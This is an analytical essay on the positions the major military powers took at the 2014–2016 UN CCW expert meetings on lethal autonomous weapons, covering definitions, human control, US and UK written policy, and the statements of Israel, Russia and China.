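# The Major Military Powers at the UN Talks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, 2014–2016

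## The three Geneva meetings and the records they left

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that find and attack targets without a person choosing or approving each one. States first debated them in a UN body in May 2013, after Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on building them. Three meetings of four or five days each followed in Geneva between May 2014 and April 2016. The meetings could not make law, but they are of interest because the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, Israel and France attended, and all six had the means to develop such weapons. These states had to decide how much to tell the other participants, who included governments and campaigners that wanted a ban.

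### The treaty and its procedure

The meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for prohibiting or restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its main text contains general provisions, while separate protocols ban or limit particular classes of weapon. There were five protocols by 2014, including a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, put the number of parties to the CCW at 123, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Israel is also a party. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wanted a ban, and wrote its reports on all three meetings.

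CCW parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Wareham (2014) pointed out in *Report on Activities* that a single state could have blocked the November 2013 decision to hold the first meeting. A government can therefore stop a proposal without winning the argument, and any proposal that passes is limited to what the least willing party will tolerate. Joshua Hughes, a doctoral student who watched the 2016 meeting and described it for Lancaster University (2016), thought its agreed recommendations contained too much compromise to be worth much.

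Supporters of stronger rules can negotiate outside the CCW, as they have done twice. After the CCW produced a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada started separate talks that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which led to a convention in 2008. However, reluctant states stay out of such treaties. Boulanin and Grip noted in *Humanitarian arms control*, a review of 2014 for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that all the main producers and users of cluster munitions remained outside the 2008 convention. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if the major military powers did not join.

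A new subject advances through the CCW in stages, and each stage needs a new mandate, a text adopted by consensus that sets what a meeting may discuss, for how long and to what end. The first stage is an informal meeting of experts, which can discuss but not negotiate. The second is a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the treaty's formal working body, which the CCW had already used for landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. Despite the name, any interested state may attend a GGE, whether or not it has joined the treaty. NGOs may also attend, and the UN translates the key documents. Only after a GGE would states consider a mandate to negotiate a protocol. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015) hoped for a GGE soon enough that the treaty's Review Conference in late 2016 could open negotiations on a sixth protocol. The April 2016 meeting recommended only that the Review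 Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the conference established the group that December, rather than opening negotiations, and gave it ten days in 2017.

### Who came and how the sessions ran

The attendance figures below are the Campaign's.

| | First meeting | Second meeting | Third meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13–16 May 2014 | 13–17 April 2015 | 11–15 April 2016 |
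| Chair | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | Michael Biontino (Germany) | Michael Biontino (Germany) |
| States attending | 87 | 90 | 94 |
| Invited speakers | 18 | 30 | 34 |
| States backing a ban by then | 5 | 8 | 14 |

Other counts differ slightly. For 2014, Wareham gave 87 nations in her overview but later 86 governments, made up of 74 parties and signatories and 12 observers. *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots news item on the same meeting, gives 87 countries but only 71 parties and signatories. For 2015, *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) gives 88 countries. On any count, turnout was high for meetings that could decide so little, and some powers took them seriously enough to staff them well. In 2016 China, Israel, Russia and the United States each sent more than six people, several of them from their capitals.

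Each meeting opened with a general exchange in which states read out prepared statements; 35 did so in 2016. In the thematic sessions that followed, invited specialists gave talks, and then delegates and some NGOs commented or asked questions. The chair had other ambassadors, known in the CCW as "friends of the chair", run many of these sessions. In 2014 the themes were technical, ethical, legal and military. In 2016 Biontino set aside a whole day for working definitions and another for the law of armed conflict, with further sessions on existing technology, human rights and ethics, and international security.

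This format let a delegation take part all week without taking a position, because asking an expert a question counts as an intervention. Some powers intervened mainly that way. The format also made the debate uneven, with 22 states speaking in one legal session in 2016 and two in the first session on security risks.

### The terms in dispute

*The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016), written by two attendees, reports that the 2016 meeting was still focused on the four issues that had emerged in 2014: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews.

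The first question was how to define autonomous weapon systems, and the three meetings did not settle it. ICRC (2014), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recorded that no internationally agreed definition existed. The ICRC briefly defined them as weapons that can independently select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition Hughes heard most often in 2016 was a very similar American one, which described a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets" with no further human involvement. Both definitions are based on what delegates called the critical functions, choosing a target and using force against it.

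France defined LAWS more narrowly. Its 2016 definition, as Wareham reported it, also required a system to move without human help, adapt to an unpredictable environment and not be entirely predictable itself. A broad definition may include weapons already in service, while a narrow one describes machines that nobody has built. Sixteen states, including France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, affirmed in 2016 that LAWS did not yet exist, but whether that was true depends on the definition each had in mind. France and the ICRC also disagreed about the word "lethal". France found it useful for separating human from non-human targets, according to Boulanin and Grip. The ICRC answered that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is.

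The legal argument was about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Everyone in Geneva agreed that LAWS would have to comply, but they disagreed about whether a machine could make these judgments and who would answer for its mistakes. Norway observed in 2016 that many core rules are based on the assumption that a human makes the decision. Germany treated it as an open question whether the programmer, producer, commander, operator or state would be responsible, whereas Sweden thought it beyond dispute that states are legally responsible for the weapons they use.

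Two other legal terms recur. A weapons review is a state's own check that a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to carry out these reviews. Several experts argued in 2016 that good reviews would make a ban unnecessary, because unlawful weapons would fail them. Campaigners doubted that states would do the reviews properly. Hughes, in his account for Lancaster University, called that a fair position, since some states rely on manufacturers' data or on other governments' reviews. The Martens Clause is a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no specific rule covers. It gave opponents of LAWS a legal argument that did not depend on an existing prohibition.

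Many states and most campaigners used the phrase "meaningful human control" for the human role that must remain in an attack. Its main promoter was Article 36, an NGO named after the provision on weapons reviews. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) called for an explicit legal requirement for such control over individual attacks. In 2015 France called the concept "too vague". The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", wording from Directive 3000.09, its defence department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016) replied to such critics that the phrase was deliberately vague because "meaningful" marked what states still had to define, and that "appropriate" or "effective" would leave the same question open.

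That is a fair answer on the adjective, but it doesn't settle the harder question of what human control requires. In 2016, Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed four elements: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the context, timely human judgment and action, and a framework for accountability. Hughes thought such a test might be looser than its promoters wanted. A commander who set the target criteria before the mission, using predictable technology and within a clear chain of responsibility, could pass it without personally firing the weapon. So a state that endorsed "human control" had not necessarily ruled anything out.

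### Support for a ban

At the first meeting, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan explicitly called for a preemptive ban, one imposed before anyone fields the weapons. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them in 2015, and Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua followed in April 2016. The total is 14 on Wareham's list, which also includes Zimbabwe, and 15 in Hughes's Lancaster University account. Both include five new supporters from the week of the 2016 meeting.

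None of the six powers was among the countries asking for a ban. The list of those countries had grown, but about four in five of the 67 countries that had given views on the subject since 2013 were not on it. The list also does not show how hard each government was prepared to push. Egypt, for example, had signed the CCW without ratifying it, and it missed the 2015 meeting.

### What each kind of record can show

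The best evidence of a government's position is the text its delegation wrote. Many of these texts survive in the UN's archive and in one kept by Reaching Critical Will, a programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The American opening statement of 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016), is marked "As delivered", which removes the usual doubt about whether the speaker kept to the script. These texts show what a government chose to state officially. They are weaker evidence of what it privately intended, and they omit anything the delegate added later from the floor.

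Coverage is also uneven, and it is thinnest for Russia and China, where it would help most. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) contains no Russian statement from the general debate, and the Campaign's list of speakers in that debate omits Russia. For the thematic sessions of 2016, Wareham linked to written statements by France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, but summarized the Russian and Chinese interventions, quoting only a few words.

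Sound recordings can fill some of this gap. The UN treats only the original speech as the official record and warns that neither the interpretation nor the automatic transcripts are authoritative, so an English quotation from a delegate who spoke Chinese or Russian may be an interpreter's wording. The recordings are also incomplete. The log for the last session of 2016, UN Geneva's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), covers nearly two hours, but the recorder ran for only 39 minutes of that time, with breaks of about 40 and 34 minutes. The log is still useful for checking other accounts. It confirms the four states that Wareham lists as commenting on the chair's draft report (China, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom), and it shows that Algeria and Sri Lanka, which she left out, also spoke that afternoon.

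The chairs' reports are less official than they look because states did not adopt them. The mandate for 2015, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required the chair to reflect the discussions objectively but to report "under his or her own responsibility". For 2016, UNODA (2016) separates Biontino's report, which was his alone, from the recommendations, which states agreed by consensus. The reports are good evidence of the range of opinion in the room, but they are poor evidence of any one state's view because a chair can attribute views to "some delegations", as Biontino did in his 2015 draft. The UN's press summaries carry even less weight. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) includes a warning that it is not an official record.

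The Campaign's reports are by far the fullest account of who said what, and they include questions and asides that no delegation published. Wareham compiled them from posted statements and from notes that she, colleagues and Harvard law students took during the meetings. She worked for Human Rights Watch, which described itself as a founder of the Campaign and said it wanted a ban in the form of a new CCW protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2016). Reaching Critical Will's daily bulletins are not an independent check on these reports, because its parent body also belonged to the Campaign.

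The Campaign's interest shows more in how it characterised events than in the facts it reported. In 2014 Wareham classed the opening statements of Russia, the United States and three others as "relatively weak", evidently meaning weak in their support for action. She also wrote that the chair's report reflected an "emerging consensus" around meaningful human control, whereas the report noted that many delegations said the idea could be useful. Occasionally the facts are in doubt too. She recorded Israel as having spoken in May 2014 on the desirability of autonomous weapons, while Boulanin and Grip of SIPRI wrote that Israel expressed no position at that meeting. Both may be right, if Israel made a passing remark that they did not count as a position. A delegation's own text is better evidence than the Campaign's paraphrase, but when only the paraphrase survives, the words it quotes directly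 are more reliable than the rest.

In April 2016 Biontino held three rounds of consultations on the recommendations, one on the Wednesday evening and the others over lunch on the next two days. They lasted more than four hours in all and were off the record, and little about them is public. He went through three drafts before states accepted a fourth. Campaign representatives attended, and Wareham spoke in the first round to ask for clear language on human control, but her report does not attribute the changes between drafts to particular delegations. One late amendment can be traced to India, which asked in the closing plenary to add the words "in the context of LAWS" after a mention of weapons reviews. For the other changes, the closest evidence is what delegations chose to say in that plenary, after the consultations had ended.

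## Written policy: the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States went into the 2014 meeting with a published policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first country to announce one. The British position was shorter, and officials set most of it out in Geneva. Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any and saw no need for a treaty against them. Both governments argued that existing law and national weapons reviews were sufficient. However, their definitions differed so much that a machine the United States classed as autonomous could fall outside the British definition.

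### The 2012 directive

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is an instruction to the American armed forces, not a law, and much of it depends on two definitions in its glossary. The first is the select-and-engage definition of an autonomous weapon, the one Hughes heard most often in Geneva. It includes weapons that a person can supervise and stop. The second defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and rank targets by itself. It may also be a missile that locks on after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker finds only the chosen targets. The distinction therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

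Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator" but not this phrase.

The testing rules require engineers to verify the hardware and software, test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If they later change the software, they must test again to confirm that the safety features still work. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or seek human input.

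Some weapons also need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and limits the chance and consequences of failure, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and a completed legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except for the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

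Three groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming, against equipment.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines at all.

The policy does not require a person to approve each target. It bans no type of weapon, so even an autonomous weapon that selected human targets could go ahead if the three officials agreed. The department does not have to publish which weapons it has reviewed or what it decided. It can rewrite the policy at any time, and the 2012 text would have lapsed in November 2022 without renewal.

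### How American delegates used it

Michael Meier delivered the American opening statements in 2015 and 2016. Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, recalled that the delegation had argued in 2014 that a robust policy process reduces the risks of new weapons. He presented the directive as such a process and added that it "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. According to Wareham, the delegation described the directive later that week as a set of minimum safeguards. In 2016 Meier repeated the "neither encourages nor prohibits" wording and invited other states to present their own policies.

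The line describes the text fairly. It also allowed the United States to discuss its safeguards at length without saying whether it planned to build the weapons.

In 2016, Egypt's delegate asked what the national policies were for if states did not have these systems. Part of the answer is that the directive covers weapons that have long existed. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States explained that the Pentagon wrote the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to describe weapons like Aegis and Phalanx, naval defence systems in use for decades. Yet Meier told the 2016 meeting that Aegis and Patriot, a land-based air defence system, were not LAWS, because the mandate concerned "emerging technologies". The two statements are compatible if LAWS are a future subset of autonomous weapons, but Meier did not say what would distinguish that subset, and he thought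 a definition unnecessary at that stage. So when the United States agreed that LAWS did not yet exist, it can't have been using the directive's definition.

He argued for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over "meaningful human control" on the grounds that humans are involved throughout a weapon's development and use, not only when it is fired. The United States made a better argument in its 2024 submission. An operator may control every part of a weapon and still press the approval button by reflex, with hardly any judgment. Automation can also serve human intentions, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and then hands it back to the pilot.

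This is a good argument against treating a button as a safeguard. It is weaker against the campaigners' version of human control, since the elements Richard Moyes proposed in 2016 already included timely human judgment and accurate information. "Appropriate" can also mean very little. The same submission argues that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, with Phalanx among its examples. If judgments made during a weapon's design count, the American phrase does not guarantee that anyone will think about a particular attack.

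### Changes in 2023 and 2026

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not radically changed, so it called the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

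The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes mostly procedural changes to the 2012 version. It adds the department's ethical principles for AI, and a flowchart and working group to help determine which weapons need senior review. A weapon must now keep to the geographic area its commander intended, as well as the time frame. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

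Other changes loosen the rules. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attacks by equipment no longer need senior review. The waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review, though a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct one.

The directive has come under pressure again in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. That summer, Tan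 (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wanted the definitions updated rather than replaced, while CSIS wanted a definition that covered the individual weapon and the rest of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

### The British pledge and definition

During the April 2015 meeting, a Foreign Office spokesperson told the Guardian that Britain did not "at present" see the need for a prohibition, because international humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". The Independent reprinted the statement under the headline *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN* (Hooton, 2015). The headline goes too far, because the spokesperson also said that Britain was not developing LAWS, that humans would always oversee and control its weapons, and that its development work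 was on remotely piloted systems.

At that week's meeting, the British delegation argued that a machine could not do the work of targeting staff. It gave a non-exhaustive list of ten "target validation" questions that these staff work through more than once before an attack. It said that a robot able to answer them would need programming beyond current technology and "beyond even that envisaged for the future", and concluded that LAWS did not exist and might never exist. The delegation pledged that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. It acknowledged a few defensive systems with an automatic mode, but said that a person always set the parameters.

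Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch welcomed the pledge but was "immediately disappointed" by what came with it. In his *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, he pointed out that Britain and France had both said they had no plan to acquire the weapons, while insisting that new law was unnecessary and undesirable. A state that will never build these weapons should have no reason to oppose a ban on them, unless it fears that the ban will cover something else.

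According to Wareham's record, Britain in 2016 defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon system as one that could understand and apply "higher level intent". It would grasp what a commander wanted to do "and perhaps more importantly why", perceive its surroundings in a sophisticated way, and decide without human oversight whether to take or abort an action. Britain added that the talks should leave out the highly automated weapons already in service.

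India complained in the same session that the definitions on offer were "self-serving", because those proposing them wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them. India did not single out Britain, but the complaint fits the British definition, which excludes everything in service. The United States made a more precise objection in a 2017 working paper, which its 2024 submission quotes. It argued that a definition based on the sophistication of machine intelligence wrongly concentrates on the machine, when what matters in law is how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. The British definition depends almost entirely on how well the machine understands, so it excludes crude weapons that pick their own targets, even though these may well be more dangerous to civilians than sophisticated ones.

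Britain's other argument in 2016 was that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Britain had just offered a detailed definition of its own, so "we" presumably meant the CCW as a whole. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert who spoke in the same session, had an answer to this argument. She said that negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks, and that some treaties regulate weapons without defining them exhaustively.

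### One munition under both definitions

Suppose a commander marks out an area on a map, loads the signal patterns of enemy air defence radars into a munition and launches it. The munition circles over the area. When a radar of the right type switches on, the munition dives into it without anyone confirming the target first.

Under the American directive, this munition looks like an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages a target after activation. In 2012, an official could have argued that it was semi-autonomous because a human had chosen "radars of this type in this area" as a "specific target group", a term the glossary did not then define. Under the 2023 definition, a group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla, and a type of target does not qualify. The munition is therefore autonomous unless the commander has already picked out a particular radar and sent the munition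 against it. It is neither defensive nor non-lethal, so it needs senior approval twice before it can go into service. In Geneva, however, the same weapon might not have counted as a LAWS, since Meier's list of exclusions included homing munitions and other existing weapons.

Under the British definition, the munition is clearly a highly automated weapon. It matches signals against a stored list. It cannot understand why the commander wants the radars destroyed, and it could not call off the attack if the purpose of the mission changed. Britain could therefore build, buy and use it without breaking its pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

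The Foreign Office's promise of human "oversight and control" might still apply, depending on whether choosing the area and the radar type before launch is enough control. The British account of automatic defensive systems suggests it could be, because the human involvement Britain cited was a person setting the parameters. But Britain made that point only about defence, and a munition that searches for targets over enemy territory is a harder case. Even so, the firm part of the pledge applied to machines that Britain thought might never exist.

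### Whether existing law and weapons reviews are enough

Opponents of new law argued that humanitarian law already covers every weapon and that legal reviews would catch the unlawful ones. Two invited lawyers, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, argued along these lines in 2015. Britain agreed and saw "no reason to believe" that the law could not cope with further automation. In 2016 it added that the operator and the commanders above them would be responsible for a weapon's use. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, which requires weapons reviews, but its own directive requires a legal review.

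The two governments reached this conclusion from different premises. Britain assumed in its ten questions that an autonomous weapon would have to make the targeting judgments itself. The United States rejected this assumption in its 2024 submission, arguing that the law binds people and states and that a weapon does not have to make legal determinations. If the American view is right, a commander might answer the British questions before launch, so it hardly matters that no robot could. If the British view is right, existing law already prohibits the weapons for the foreseeable future, and a treaty confirming this would add little restriction.

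The United States did propose an addition to existing law. In 2015 it suggested that states might write down best practices for weapons reviews, and it hoped to agree on a document that November. In 2016 Meier asked for the Review Conference to start work on a non-binding text that would cover policy, technical and operational practice as well as law. He presented it as an interim step that would not endorse LAWS. The delegation later explained that it meant "more than a legal review", as quoted on *CCW Treaty*, a web page of the US mission in Geneva. It added that a reviewer of an autonomous weapon should pay particular attention to whether the weapon was predictable and reliable. The Netherlands also wanted a guide to best practices, but it gave meaningful human control as an example, and the Americans were trying to avoid that phrase.

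China's delegate replied in 2015 by asking why, if Article 36 came first, states went on to create the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 36 dates from 1977 and both treaties are later, so states with a duty to review their weapons still found that they needed specific prohibitions. This refutes the claim that reviews make prohibitions redundant in general, though it doesn't prove that autonomous weapons need a prohibition. In 2016 China added that reviews had "deficiencies" as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", since each state judges its own weapons.

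In 2016 India observed that not all states carry out reviews, and asked those that do how often they had rejected a weapon, whether during study, at deployment or afterwards. Several states described their procedures in that session, but Wareham's account contains no figure from any of them. A low figure would not have proved the reviews ineffective, because designers may drop an unlawful idea long before lawyers see it. But without any figures, other governments had to trust that the reviews worked.

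India had raised a more technical problem the year before. Weapons gain autonomy gradually, so it is unclear when an upgraded system becomes a new weapon that needs a review. The American directive partly addresses this with its rules on retesting and, since 2023, on new senior reviews after substantial changes, but those rules bind only the United States.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC encouraged every state to conduct reviews, but warned that states might apply the law inconsistently if everything were left to them. In its closing statement in 2015, the ICRC said that efforts to promote reviews were no substitute for considering limits at the international level. The NGO Article 36 made a similar point more bluntly, citing low compliance and little transparency. The American document might have made reviews more thorough,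 but two careful states could still have reached opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A review also applies the law as it stands, so it cannot settle whether the law should let a machine select a human target.

Both governments have since moved some way towards written rules. In 2022 they joined four other states in proposing a set of principles and good practices, which resembles the earlier American idea. By 2023 they were co-sponsoring draft articles that include prohibitions, for example on autonomous weapons designed to target civilians or to carry out attacks for which commanders would not be responsible. In the American submission of 2024, the previous administration presented these articles as ways to implement existing law. The articles would allow a commander to rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence, so a state could still field the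 radar-hunting munition.

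## Statements in the room: military benefits and the positions of Israel, Russia and China

The positions of Israel, Russia and China are known mostly from what their delegates said in the sessions rather than from published policy. Israel defended the weapons most strongly, and in 2016 it openly rejected a ban. Russia supported human control in 2015 but proposed no rule to protect it. China criticised the weapons more sharply than the other major powers, and by the end of 2016 it supported a treaty on their use.

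### The benefits that the United States and Israel claimed

Wareham recorded the American delegation arguing over several sessions in 2014 that autonomy in existing systems could make them more accurate, that unmanned platforms could reduce collateral damage, and that defensive weapons protected soldiers and civilians against attacks with little warning. The delegation also suggested that a weapon that had lost contact with its operators could deactivate itself at the last moment if circumstances changed. In 2015 it described LAWS as a possible force multiplier that would let the same number of troops do more, and said they might help in peacekeeping or in deterring human rights violations. In 2016 it again raised precision and civilian casualties.

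Much of this case rested on weapons that the United States wanted to leave out of the talks. An unmanned aircraft may well be more accurate than a crewed one, but a remote pilot can still choose its targets. The delegation had said in its opening statement that the talks were not about remotely operated systems. Defence against sudden attacks is a better argument for autonomy, because people may react too slowly. Yet the obvious examples, Aegis and Patriot, were among the systems Meier excluded from LAWS.

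Self-deactivation is a real humanitarian advantage, but a missile could be able to stop itself even if a person had chosen its target. Mistakenly stopping is also less harmful than mistakenly attacking, since a needless abort wastes a munition while a wrong attack may kill civilians. The force-multiplier argument, however, applies to autonomy itself, because remote control ties up crews. The same advantage worried Japan and Pakistan, which warned in 2014 that such weapons could make governments more willing to use force.

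Israel's claims were more directly about autonomous weapons. In 2014 it argued that these weapons might comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do, because they would be more predictable and would not act on emotion. In the opening exchange of the 2015 talks, according to Wareham, Israel was the only state to suggest that the weapons might have benefits. It asked others to keep "an open mind" about "possible positive capabilities".

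Wareham recorded no figures, trials or case studies from either delegation to support these claims, but her notes are summaries and may omit some evidence. Both governments said the weapons did not exist, so nobody could have had performance data for them. However, the United States had run automated air defences for decades and could have presented their record, including their errors.

### What the invited experts thought

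On the first day in 2014, two roboticists debated whether autonomous weapons were desirable. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, the best-known advocate of their humanitarian benefits, called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He thought robots could become faster and smarter than soldiers and behave more ethically, and so save civilian lives. He considered a ban premature, but said nobody should deploy the weapons unless they could comply with humanitarian law. He also supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. The American delegation took up his question of how fewer civilian deaths would change the ethical calculation, but Wareham did not record it taking up his moratorium.

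Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a member of the Campaign. He replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish civilians from combatants. He considered proportionality harder still, because no formula can weigh military advantage against civilian lives and the law relies on an experienced commander's judgment. He also rejected Arkin's scenario of one country using the weapons in limited circumstances. He argued that once the weapons had spread, nobody could know how different devices would interact or how any of them would behave against an adaptive enemy.

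Better sensors and software could answer Sharkey's point about distinction but not, by themselves, his point about interaction, because each side would keep its software secret and neither could test its weapons against the other's.

The argument about emotion came up again in the legal session. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva said computers would not commit crimes such as rape. Heather Roff of ICRAC answered that rape is often state policy. Her reply exposes a weakness in the Israeli argument, because a machine without anger or fear will still obey a criminal order. Spain noted that taking emotion out of war would remove pity and empathy along with hatred and panic.

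Two of the officers who spoke in 2014 doubted that armed forces would gain much from autonomous weapons. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, accepted that the weapons were part of a revolution in military affairs but said they "don't generate new capability". Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces said no one was planning to deploy such systems. He expected them to be expensive to buy and maintain, and thought their use "very unlikely" in populated areas, where troops need contact with people to win them over. Both men spoke in a personal capacity.

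Their doubts applied mainly to some kinds of war. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in the same session that 23 countries were developing armed drones. He said a military might take the human out of the loop for two main reasons, speed and lost communications. Neither depends on winning over a population, and both matter in fighting between well-equipped armies. Scharre's account has held up better. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), recent conflicts have involved AI-enabled drones and targeting platforms with significant autonomous functions. Militaries now clearly want such weapons, but that does not show that the weapons spare civilians.

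### Israel: case by case, and no ban

Israel did not speak in the general exchange of 2014 but set out its approach on the third morning. It said nobody could foresee the technology 10 to 30 years ahead, so it was "unfounded" to argue that autonomous weapons could never reach certain capabilities. Israel therefore wanted states to assess each system separately. It said a person could simplify a weapon's task by limiting it to a certain territory, type of target or mission, and engineers could program the weapon to hold fire and wait for human input when the situation was unclear.

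This partly answers Sharkey. A weapon that attacks only warships in a stretch of open sea does not need to tell civilians from combatants. Britain made a similar point in 2014, suggesting that some systems might be lawful if used where no civilians were present and under a high level of human oversight. Roff replied that there are no unoccupied spaces, and she doubted that a weapon could be confined to one domain, such as the air or the sea. The disagreement is about how far a commander can rely on such limits once the weapon is out of contact. That depends on where the weapon is used and how long it keeps searching.

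Israel's argument from uncertainty also applies to the weapons' claimed benefits. If nobody can foresee these machines, nobody can yet say that they will be more predictable than soldiers. If their benefits depend on limits of territory, target and task, a treaty could require those limits without giving up the benefits. Israel preferred to let the state using the weapon set them. In 2015 it said that human judgment would be part of every phase from research to the decision to use a weapon, and that LAWS would "operate as designed and programmed by humans". The people who developed and used them would be responsible for keeping them within the law.

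According to Wareham, Israel and the United States were the only states in 2015 that explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Wareham also reported that in the 2016 general exchange, Israel said it did not support the call for a treaty ban and proposed a "step-by-step approach" instead.

Israel was still resisting binding rules in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, listed Israel, Russia and the United States among the states opposed to a timetable for such rules. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) named the same three as opponents of a binding treaty. Both are brief news accounts, so they are better evidence of Israel's position than of its reasons.

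### Russia: human control without a rule

In 2014 Russia mostly urged patience. It said that states were "only at the very beginning of the path" and were discussing future weapons, and in the closing session it saw no need to hurry. Its one substantive point in the legal debate was that humanitarian law was written for human beings and therefore matters more when a weapon has autonomy.

Russia went further in its 2015 statements, one of which Wareham called its most substantive intervention to date. It said that the human factor in decisions to use automated and autonomous weapons should be kept, and should even increase "as the level of autonomy increases". It also affirmed, for the first time, the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons.

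The statement about losing control commits Russia to little, since no army wants weapons it cannot control. The one about the human factor is hard to interpret. If autonomy means that people do less, their role cannot grow with it. The statement makes sense if Russia meant that more autonomous weapons need more human work elsewhere, for example in testing, setting limits or supervising. That would bring Russia's position close to the American idea of human judgment across a weapon's whole life. Russia did not say whether it meant this. At the end of the week it said that it still had questions about "meaningful" human control and promised to do "serious homework".

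In 2016 Russia was still asking what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) meant, and what counted as lethal. It declined to define LAWS because the matter was "complex", though it thought a Swiss working definition worth discussing. That broad definition covered any system that could partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by humanitarian law, notably in targeting. Russia did not endorse it, and by the end of the meeting was calling more formal talks premature.

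### The dispute over the Martens Clause

Russia differed from the United States on the Martens Clause, the treaty provision on humanity and public conscience. In 2014 the United States said the clause does not prohibit any weapon and only repeats that customary principles apply where there is no specific law. It did not see how those principles would prohibit autonomy. It also warned that people often denounce new weapons, and that if public opinion could make a weapon unlawful, the law would change with every shift in opinion. Two invited lawyers took a similar view. Nils Melzer said the clause was not a binding rule, and Matthew Waxman said it imposed no additional requirements.

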